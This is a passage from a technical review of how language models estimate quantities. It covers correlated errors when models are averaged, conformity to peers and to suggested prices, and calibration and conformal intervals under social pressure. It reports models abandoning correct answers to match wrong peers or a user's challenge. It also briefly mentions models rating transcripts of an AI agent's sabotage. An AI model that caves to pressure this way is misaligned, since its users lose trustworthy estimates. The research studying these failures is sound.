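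An evaluation that compares only the counts would reward this behaviour whenever the stated number is correct. Supplying the true count raised GPT-5.4's score for the number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, while its score for locating them stayed at about 0.20. The false low count raised its location score to 0.28, and also raised the location scores of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The location score penalizes false alarms more than omissions, so the models presumably scored higher because they listed only the errors they were surest of.

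### Why ten estimates can be worth fewer than two

Averaging several models' estimates should reduce error, because some will be too high and others too low. How much it helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose there are N estimates, each with standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of r × s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

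(s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With ten estimates and s = 20, the standard deviation of the average is 6.3 when r = 0 and 14.8 when r = 0.5. Even a thousand estimates would only reduce it to 14.1 when r = 0.5. N estimates with correlation r do as well as N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent ones, so ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 do as well as 1.8 independent ones.

Discussion can cause a similar loss of accuracy even if the first estimates are independent. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) models this with agents that repeatedly average each other's estimates. If the final answer is a weighted average of the first estimates, its variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights, where s is the standard deviation of each first estimate. With s = 20, ten equal weights of 0.1 again give a standard deviation of 6.3. If one influential agent has a weight of 0.55 and the other nine have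 0.05 each, the standard deviation rises to 11.4.

Agreement can therefore increase without making the average estimate more accurate. Suppose the true value is 100 and four models estimate 90, 110, 130 and 150. After seeing each other's answers, they revise their estimates to 117, 119, 121 and 123. The average is 120 both times, but someone who saw only the second set would think the estimates were accurate to within a few units.

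### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this correlation with 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and a remainder that varies from answer to answer.

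The shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance in the typical model (r = 0.906), so thirty answers are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been centred on the true value.

The copies had not communicated at this stage. They shared an error because they had the same mistaken idea of the quantity, and their remaining errors were uncorrelated.

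The researchers then let teams of five read each other's answers and revise twice. The middle half of a team's answers typically spanned a factor of about 1.6 before the discussion and about 3% after it, a 93% reduction in spread on the logarithmic scale. The shared error had a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 400, both before and after. Averaging and discussion together lowered the error by 2.1% compared with a single agent's answer, but required fifteen answers instead of one.

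A control in a second set of runs showed that the small gain came from the chance to reconsider, not from seeing peers' answers. Models that revised twice while seeing only their own previous answer improved by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 for models that saw their peers' answers. Seeing peers' answers did produce agreement, as the spread fell by 78% with them and almost doubled without them.

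Because of a software fault, some agents saw a wrong version of a teammate's answer, but excluding the affected teams did not change these results. The models ran without extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

### Teams of different models

Different models make less similar mistakes than copies of the same model do. In the Fermi problems, single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with their single-model teams. No combination did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

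Discussion among different models can do more than average their numbers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite photographs of a jar containing between 38 and 589 small disks. Each model estimated the number alone, discussed it with the other two in short messages until they agreed, and then gave a new individual estimate.

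| Estimate | Average squared error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|
| One model, before discussion | 0.230 |
| Average of the three models' first estimates | 0.195 |
| Number agreed in discussion | 0.164 |
| One model, after discussion | 0.159 |

In another version, the models saw each other's numbers but could not discuss them. Their estimates improved, though less than with discussion. Part of that improvement requires no judgment about which model is right, because if all three models simply adopted the average of their numbers, the error would fall from 0.230 to 0.195.

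Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that discussion among three copies of one model did not improve on averaging, which agrees with the results on Fermi problems. Gemini alone was also more accurate than the mixed group at counting disks. But Gemini did worse than the group at reviewing research papers, where Claude was the best of the three models, so it may be hard to know in advance which model to trust.

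In another task, models rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour looked in transcripts of sabotage. After discussion, 417 of 447 individual ratings (93%) exactly repeated the value the group had agreed on. The new ratings were more accurate than the first ones, but three ratings that repeat the same agreed value should count as one opinion.

### What contaminates an average of forecasts

Models may also agree on a forecast because they have read the outcome. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the web, but many of the events had happened before the models' training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions about these events and 44% of the questions about later ones.

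This contamination made the large commercial models look much better than they were. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Averaging cannot remove contamination, and several models trained on the same news story can look like independent forecasters who reached the same conclusion.

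On the 94 clean questions, the plain average of all 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Douven then used the older questions to learn a weight for each model, which improved the score to 0.241 with logistic regression and 0.264 with a small neural network. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were more independent of the others' (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. Douven concludes that the gain comes from combining different patterns of error.

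A simpler explanation is that the learned forecasts were less extreme. One formula that Douven extracted uses only two models and scores 0.243:

forecast = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku 4.5's.

Because d lies between −1 and 1, this formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. It improves on the plain average by 0.070, but answering 50% every time would have improved on that average by 0.063. Most of the formula's advantage could therefore come from avoiding extreme forecasts, and little from the models' disagreement.

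### Conformity counted in fixed choices

Most conformity experiments in 2026 used multiple-choice questions. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. On questions they had answered correctly alone, the models switched to the wrong option 13.3% of the time on average. The rate was 10.4% for the six models that could solve at least 70% of the questions alone. By comparison, people went along with the wrong answer about 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on judging the length of lines.

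The lower rate doesn't mean models are more independent than people in general. Asch's participants could see the right answer, while the models faced tasks of varying difficulty and conformed most on those they found hardest. Estimating prices and damages is closer to the hard tasks. When one other participant gave the correct answer, conformity fell to about 5.5% in Asch's experiment but stayed at about 14% in the models.

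Other designs produce much higher rates. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) kept the model's first answer in the conversation, showed the model six peers' answers and asked again. Four small models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time when all six peers were wrong. Soffer and colleagues asked the question in a new conversation, without the model's first answer. The two papers used different models and questions, but the contrast resembles Claude's behaviour in the T-shirt experiment, where a challenge after the first answer had far more effect than an early suggestion.

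Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. Unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised the rate of helpful changes by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. But in the baseline condition, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This already pushed models towards the truth, which left less room for correct peers to help. The final rates are much closer than the increases, and the questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder.

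Models can also conform when their peers have no useful information. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) assigned each of six models a preference for displaying an apple or a banana, told it that others disagreed, and had it vote. Four models followed the others more often when the ballot showed their name than when it was anonymous. Naming the voter adds no evidence about which fruit to display, so this is closer to what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, although the models may only be role-playing a person at a meeting.

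Like flip counts, these rates don't measure how far a number would move. Suppose a model's neutral estimate is 100, all its peers answer 200, and it adopts 200 in 10% of runs. The conformity rate is 10% regardless of what happens in the other runs. If the model stays at 100 in those runs, the average weight on the peers' number is 0.1. If it moves to 130 in them, the average weight is 0.37.

Partial movement matters even more in a group. If every member moves three quarters of the way to the group's average, nobody has adopted anyone else's number and the average stays the same, but the spread falls by 75%. The measure in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) can capture such movement because it estimates how strongly each update depends on the peers' answers, the model's previous answer and its first answer. By this measure, models followed their peers more closely than people did,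 which is the opposite of what the comparison with Asch suggests.

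## Calibration for categories and calibration for quantities

The spread of a model's repeated answers is a poor guide to how far off an estimate may be, so calibration methods use the model's record on questions with known answers. Researchers developed the best-known methods for answers chosen from a fixed list, and these methods need changes before they work for quantities such as a price or an award.

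### Answers from a fixed list

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

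ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 percentage points.

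The gap can be much larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra state its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then try to resolve them. Its stated chance averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the conjectures, giving an ECE of 51.3 points. The ECE nearly equals the difference between those two percentages, which happens only when a model is overconfident in nearly every bin.

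Temperature scaling corrects such a gap with a single number. It applies the temperature T, which also controls randomness when a model writes, to the scores z of the listed options:

p(option k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Researchers choose the temperature T that gives the correct answers the highest probability on questions they have set aside. If four options have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the top option has a probability of 81% at T = 1 and 55% at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

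Isotonic regression works on the confidence itself. It finds the function f that minimizes

Σ (f(confidence) − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f may never fall as confidence rises. In the example, it maps 60% to 50%, 80% to 65% and 95% to 80%. If only 12 of the 20 answers at 95% had been correct, their accuracy would have been lower than that of the answers at 80%. The method would then have merged the two groups and mapped both to 38 / 60, or 63%.

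Guo and colleagues tried these corrections on networks that classify images and documents. For one image classifier, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Neither method helped on a set of news articles where the ECE was already below 1%. Both methods rely on future questions coming from the same distribution as the ones used to fit the correction.

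These methods carry over easily to language models when the answer is a single token from a short list, according to a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. A fixed list also allows a consistency check, because the options' probabilities must add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in each of four options separately. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented the answer as the user's.

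### What changes when the answer is a price

ECE counts each answer as right or wrong. If the best price for a T-shirt is $64, answers of $63.71 and $10 are both wrong. Researchers could count any answer within $5 as correct, but that limit would be arbitrary, and an answer of $58 would still count the same as $10.

Probabilities are also harder to get for quantities than for categories. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out that a number usually takes several tokens and that a model often settles its order of magnitude late. Llama-2-7B, for example, writes one digit at a time, so after a first digit of 6, a price could still become $6, $65 or $650.

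Temperature scaling treats the digits of a price as unrelated categories, so it ignores how far apart two prices are. Suppose a model estimating a two-digit price gives the first digit 6 a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly between 7 and 9. A higher T makes 7 and 9 more likely by the same amount, although if the true price is in the sixties, an estimate in the seventies would be a much smaller mistake than one in the nineties.

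Repeated sampling avoids this problem but takes more compute. Piskorz and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each series of numbers, then trained a small network to predict the distribution of those samples from the model's activations. It identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time, before the model had written a digit. However, because the small network learned to predict the model's answers, it reproduces any errors in those answers.

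Researchers can also ask for a distribution directly. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in print, such as the average funding of non-tech companies outside the US with more than ten employees. The models described their uncertainty with a standard curve, such as a bell curve, and chose its centre and width. On company funding, OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well as an estimate based on five randomly chosen companies. Its error was 1.17 times that of a five-sample estimate on health statistics and 2.42 times on salaries.

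### Probabilities and dollar amounts

A probability is a continuous number too, but it describes an event that either happens or doesn't. This is why isotonic regression works directly on forecasts like those in prediction markets. If past events forecast at about 70% happened 55% of the time, researchers can correct the next 70% forecast to 55%.

The same procedure doesn't work for dollar estimates. Past estimates of about $65 correspond to a set of true prices, which might average $72, rather than to a share of events that happened. Isotonic regression could learn to replace $65 with $72, which would correct a tendency to guess too low, but the result would still be a single number with no indication of its likely error.

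Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, solved this by applying isotonic regression to the probabilities in a forecast and leaving the dollar amounts alone. A distribution over prices answers a whole series of yes/no questions, such as whether the price is below $50, below $60 or below $70. The price that a model puts at 95% likely to exceed the true one is its 95% quantile. Quantile calibration means that, for every level p,

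share of true values at or below the p quantile = p.

Suppose a model gives three quantiles for each of 100 products.

| Stated quantile | True prices at or below it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 95% | 80 |

The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile should contain 90 of the 100 true prices, but it contains only 60. Kuleshov and colleagues' method relabels the stated 95% quantile as an 80% quantile. The new 95% quantile is a higher stated quantile, perhaps the 99.8% one, that 95 of the true prices fall below.

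They tried this with two kinds of conventional statistical model on eight datasets, and it reduced the calibration error in 14 of the 16 combinations. But relabelling can't extend a distribution beyond the values it already contains. If 1,000 sampled answers all lie between $50 and $85, and a third of the true prices lie outside that range, no interval between two quantiles of those answers can contain 90% of the true prices.

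The series of yes/no questions is also the basis for the continuous ranked probability score, which Renda and colleagues used to score whole distributions. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so a distribution scores well if it puts most of its probability close to the true value.

### Scoring an interval

Many experiments ask only for a lower and an upper bound, which form a prediction interval. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true value, and it should be close to 90% for 90% intervals. Coverage also depends on which responses researchers count. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) excluded responses without three usable numbers, and most of these were requests for more information. Excluding cases where a model sensibly asks for clarification could make its coverage look better or worse than it would be in use.

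Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A model could give an interval from $0 to $1 billion for nine products out of ten and from $1 to $2 for the tenth, and its coverage would be about 90%. The Winkler interval score therefore penalizes width as well as misses:

score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × distance from the true value to the interval

The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value, and α is the permitted share of misses (0.10 for a 90% interval). Lower scores are better. If the true price is $85, a 90% interval from $50 to $80 scores 30 + 20 × 5 = 130, and one from $40 to $90 scores 50.

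The factor 2 / α makes honest reporting the best strategy. Raising the upper bound by $1 adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 2 / α if the true value lies above the new bound. These changes cancel on average when the probability of a value above the bound is α / 2, or 5% for a 90% interval. The same holds for the lower bound, so the best 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. The penalty for a miss rises to 200 per unit for 99% intervals, so scores at different levels aren't comparable.

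### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals using the errors a model made on earlier cases. The version below comes from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019).

1. Collect n cases with known answers that played no part in building the model.
2. Get an interval from L to U for each case.
3. Give each case the score s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true value. The score is positive if the interval missed, and it measures by how much. It is negative if the true value was inside the interval.
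4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new case, use the interval from L − q to U + q.

With 19 past products and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest score, q, is $12, a new interval of $55 to $75 becomes $43 to $87. If q is negative, the original intervals were wider than necessary and the method narrows them.

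The guarantee holds because, if the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 / 20, or 90%, chance of falling in the first 18 places, and when it does, the widened interval contains the true value. This works even if the model's estimates are inaccurate or its stated uncertainty is misleading. A 99% target needs at least 99 past cases, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list.

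The formal version of "resembles" is exchangeability. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but T-shirts followed by houses don't, and neither do plain prompts followed by prompts that add a manager's opinion.

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Renda and colleagues found that models were underconfident about salaries but overconfident about company funding. A margin fitted to a mixture of the two could cover 90% of the figures overall while covering nearly all the salaries and too few of the funding figures. A fixed margin in dollars causes a related problem, since $12 is a large correction for a pair of socks and a trivial one for a house. Working with logarithms helps because the margin becomes a percentage.

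Romano and colleagues designed their version to let the interval width vary from case to case. Earlier methods usually gave every estimate an interval of about the same width. In a simulation where some cases were much less predictable than others, both approaches covered about 91% of the true values, but the average width was 1.99 when the starting intervals were already wider for the harder cases, compared with 2.91 for the earlier approach.

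When answers come from a fixed list, conformal prediction returns a set of options. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), two models reached coverage close to the 90% target after temperature scaling. Qwen's sets contained between 2.2 and 2.7 of the four options on English questions. Jais's sets contained 86% to 92% of the options on Arabic questions, so they ruled out few of them. Similarly, an interval for a price can reach its coverage target but be too wide to use.

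### FermiEval

Two benchmarks measure how well language models produce intervals for quantities. Their prompts contain no social pressure, such as a suggested figure or a challenge to an answer, so the results describe models' uncertainty about estimates made without it.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are whole powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and models give their bounds as powers of ten too. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, using half of the questions to fit corrections and half to test them.

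On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, with Winkler scores before and after conformal adjustment.

| Target | Coverage before adjustment | Winkler score before | Winkler score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 27.92 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59% | 55.58 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 64% | 237.57 | 108.98 |

Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the target at every level. It also cut the Winkler score at the 99% level by an average of 59% across the three models. Epstein and colleagues highlight a cut of 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini.

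The adjusted intervals may still be of little use. When coverage is exactly 99%, the Winkler score equals the average width plus twice the average distance by which the misses fall outside their intervals (200 × 0.01 = 2). A score of 109 could mean that the intervals span 49 powers of ten and the misses average 30. In any combination, the widths, the misses or both must be enormous. A few extreme questions probably cause this, since the benchmark allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. With 500 calibration questions, the margin for 99% intervals is the fifth-largest calibration score, so a handful of very bad estimates determines the width of every interval.

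Epstein and colleagues also tried a correction that uses GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for its first token. This is possible because an answer such as 13 is a single token, so the estimate becomes a choice from a list again. The method adds powers of ten, most probable first, until their total probability reaches the target. Coverage rose to between 85% and 90%, but the Winkler score at the 90% target worsened from 27.92 to 33.32. The first token of a price in dollars and cents would not contain enough information for this method.

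### QuantSightBench

FermiEval's models are small, and its questions are unusual. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 larger models on 1,000 questions based on news reports, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval. (The researchers added no opinions, though some of the articles may quote analysts' forecasts.)

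No model reached 90% coverage. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Most models covered more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A single conformal margin would therefore probably be too wide for small quantities and too narrow for large ones, even on a logarithmic scale.

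More reasoning helped some models. When the models received background information but no search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% with low reasoning effort to 72.6% with high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76.0% and 78.4%, slightly above its coverage with the search tool.

Qin and Andriushchenko show interval widths mainly in charts and summarize interval quality with a Winkler score calculated on logarithms. GPT-5.4 scored 7.32 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.00, but the widths can't be inferred from these scores. If the true value is 100, an interval from 60 to 70 scores about 7.3, and so does one from 2.6 to 3,850. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude from Claude Sonnet 4.5's high score that its intervals were wide and still missed, but narrow intervals that missed by a lot could also produce a high score.

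They also found that models gave relatively wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, and took this as a sign that models adjust their uncertainty to the difficulty of the question. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which could produce this pattern by itself. If a model estimates 100 with an interval from 80 to 120, and the true value is 100, the relative error is 0 and the relative width is 0.4. If the true value is 10, the relative error is 9 and the relative width is 4. The less accurate estimate appears more uncertain even though the interval is the same.

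Changing the prompt gives clearer evidence that models can adjust the width of their intervals. Three models gave wider intervals when the researchers asked for 95% intervals instead of 80%, though the gap between target and actual coverage still grew. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Coverage is also low outside general knowledge and news. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated causal effects from data, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time.

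### Why the intervals are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. They call this a perception tunnel. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, its position varies at random, and the model gives quantiles of the slice as if it were the whole distribution. A 90% interval then contains only 90% of the slice, which gives a testable formula:

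coverage = β × target

With β = 0.65, coverage should be about 59% for 90% intervals, 62% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, which is close given that chance alone produces errors of about two percentage points with 500 questions. But a simpler explanation fits at least as well. The model may have given nearly the same interval whatever level the prompt requested, which would keep coverage at about 62%.

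QuantSightBench is evidence against the simpler account, at least for larger models, whose intervals widened as the target rose. The growing shortfall in coverage is also consistent with the tunnel formula. If β is 0.85, coverage should be 12 points too low at a target of 80% and about 14 points too low at 95%. This is weak support because many other kinds of overconfidence would also produce a growing gap. The theory allows β to differ between questions, so it is consistent with the lower coverage for large numbers but doesn't explain it.

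The results from OpenEstimate are harder to reconcile with the theory. A slice can't contain more than the whole distribution, so the tunnel can make a model overconfident but never underconfident. Yet models were underconfident about salaries. Renda and colleagues also found that models tended to overestimate. A slice whose position varies evenly in both directions would not produce that bias, so the underlying distribution must sometimes be wrong as well.

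Asking for 50% intervals would be a better test. The tunnel formula with β = 0.65 predicts coverage of about 33%, while a model that always gives the same interval would still cover about 62% and would now look underconfident.

The theory also suggests a remedy that needs no past cases. Researchers would ask the model for the same 90% interval many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. If the slices move around within a sound distribution, the combined interval should have the right coverage. Epstein and colleagues prove this under their assumptions but report no experiment.

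## Whether corrections hold under pressure

Researchers usually fit calibration methods on neutral prompts, but an office pricing tool will also receive briefs in which a manager or consultant has named a figure. No published experiment appears to have fitted a calibration method designed for categories to quantities and then tested it under social pressure. The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and probabilities. For quantities, a calculation with the T-shirt prices illustrates how large the errors could be.

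### A 90% interval after a suggestion of $90

In the pricing experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral prices averaged $56.97 with a standard deviation of $5.35. An interval extending $8.80 (1.645 × $5.35) on either side of the model's answer would contain the right price about 90% of the time, because about 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. This assumes that the right price is the neutral average, that the model's answers follow a bell curve, and that their standard deviation stays at $5.35 under pressure.

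A suggestion of $90 before the first answer raised the average price by $17.76. The interval then contains the original average of $56.97 only if an answer is at least 17.76 − 8.80 = $8.96, or 1.67 standard deviations, below the new average. About 5% of answers are that low. The same calculation works for the other suggestions.

| Suggested price | Shift | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
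| $26 | −$8.30 | 54% |
| $47 | −$4.51 | 78% |
| $58 | +$3.55 | 83% |
| $70 | +$11.42 | 31% |
| $90 | +$17.76 | 5% |
| $160 | +$12.74 | 23% |
| $1,000 | +$5.55 | 72% |

The absurd suggestion of $1,000 does much less damage than the reasonable one of $70, because the model largely ignored it.

The first assumption matters most. If the right price were $70, the neutral interval would contain it only 21% of the time, and the $90 suggestion would raise coverage to 77%. The example therefore shows that an interval with the right coverage on neutral prompts can lose nearly all of it when one sentence changes, but it doesn't prove that GPT's price got worse. The bell curve is also a rough fit, since well over half of the neutral answers were exactly $58.

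### Why past errors stop being a guide

Conformal prediction sets intervals from a model's past errors, and its coverage guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with earlier ones. The guarantee no longer holds if the earlier briefs were all neutral and the new one includes a suggested price. Even if the shirt is ordinary, the suggestion changes the distribution of the model's errors.

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured this failure on multiple-choice questions, so the outcome is a category rather than a number. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers used those answers to set a probability cut-off. Every option above the cut-off went into a prediction set, which contained the correct answer 90% of the time. When the researchers then showed the models a fabricated conversation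 in which six messages from peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of sets containing the correct answer fell to 73.9%. It rose to about 94% when the peers were unanimously right or gave mixed answers.

These averages combine gains and losses. In one of the three groups of runs, peers who gave wrong answers pushed the correct answer out of the set on 19.8% of questions and brought it into the set on 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. The loss also varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were about equally confident when they answered alone, but the probability of the correct answer fell about five times as far in Qwen. With a separate cut-off for each model, Qwen's coverage dropped to 61%, while Gemma's stayed at 90%. A model's confidence on neutral prompts is therefore a poor predictor of whether its calibration will hold under pressure. The share of answers that flipped under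 pressure predicted this much better, even when Hu and Su measured it on a different kind of task.

Coverage fell most on questions where the models were unsure but the prediction set still usually included the correct answer, dropping from 87% to 47% for the four models combined. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since these answers were closest to the cut-off. But it also fits Owusu and Feldman's finding that irrelevant numbers have more influence on models with low confidence. Average coverage can therefore look tolerable while the intervals fail on the estimates for which people need them most.

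A standard repair for changed conditions gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a case x is

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in the calibration data.

Hu and Su point out that weighting has no effect here if x is the question, because the questions are the same in both settings and every weight is 1. If x also includes the peers' messages, the weights do differ, but an attacker could keep changing the messages. In an office with no attacker, the mix of suggestions might be stable enough to estimate. Even then, weighting can't correct a purely neutral calibration set, because the set contains no cases with suggestions to give more weight to.

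### What recalibration would require

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure was the repair that worked. It restored Hu and Su's average coverage to 90.0% and raised coverage on the vulnerable questions from 47% to 84%. It did so by enlarging the prediction sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts on its own only when the set contains a single option would have acted on 3.6% of the questions, compared with 44.6% when both the prompts and the calibration were neutral.

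The effect on price intervals would be similar. After the $90 suggestion, an interval centred on GPT's answer would have to extend about $24.60 on either side to contain $56.97 in 90% of runs, making it 2.8 times as wide as the original. If half of the briefs were neutral and half contained the suggestion, a single margin of about $22.30 would give 90% coverage overall. But it would cover 80% of the cases with the suggestion and nearly 100% of the neutral cases, where the intervals would be much wider than necessary.

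Separate margins for neutral and pressured briefs would avoid this, but each margin needs its own past cases with known answers, and for most products nobody knows the best price even in hindsight. The suggestions in the pressured cases would also have to match those in current briefs in size, source and timing, because all three changed the T-shirt prices. If a company can recognize which briefs contain a suggestion, it would be easier to delete that sentence before the model reads it.

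Calibration can also fail without social pressure. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing the temperature, or the numerical precision of a model's weights, can invalidate a calibration even when the questions stay the same. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how a model's own earlier answers change its confidence, using follow-up questions that neither agree nor disagree with it. A calibration made on first answers, without pressure, may therefore not apply to later answers, even in a friendly conversation.

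### What repeated answers conceal

Someone without past cases might run the same prompt many times and use the spread of the answers as the interval. This fails when pressure narrows the spread. After McKinsey suggested $70, GPT's prices averaged $68.04 with a standard deviation of only $0.80. A 90% interval based on that spread runs from about $66.70 to $69.40, compared with $48.20 to $65.80 for neutral answers. The two intervals are for the same shirt but don't overlap, and the one produced under pressure looks almost seven times as precise.

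Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model responds to it. If the prompt contains a suggestion, that suggestion affects every run, as does any mistaken idea the model has of the quantity. More runs therefore give a more precise estimate of the average answer under pressure, but they do not bring it closer to the average answer to a neutral prompt.

An average is also misleading when answers form two clusters. After one challenge with a price of $160, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly $160 in 12.6% of conversations, and its other prices averaged about $68. The overall average was about $80, a price it rarely gave. The standard deviation was at least $30, so a bell-curve interval would run from about $30 to $130. Most of that range is empty, and it leaves out the $160 answers. It would be more useful to list the clusters and their shares, along with the neutral estimate to show which cluster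 the challenge had created.

The standard calibration methods for categories can't repair either problem, because they use only the model's output. Temperature scaling never changes which answer is most probable, so if a suggestion has moved the most probable answer from $58 to $90, no temperature will move it back. Isotonic regression gives every 70% forecast the same correction, whether the forecast reached 70% because of the evidence or because a user pushed it up from 55%.

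### Correcting a prior and carrying the correction forward

Atwell and colleagues tried a correction that does extend to answers under pressure. Their outcome is a probability. True outcomes were available only for the priors, which the models gave before any evidence, so the method has to carry what it learns there over to the posteriors:

1. Fit isotonic regression to the priors, using the true outcomes.
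2. Multiply the odds of each stated posterior by (odds of corrected prior) / (odds of original prior).
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the posterior that the model's answers imply, starting from the corrected prior.

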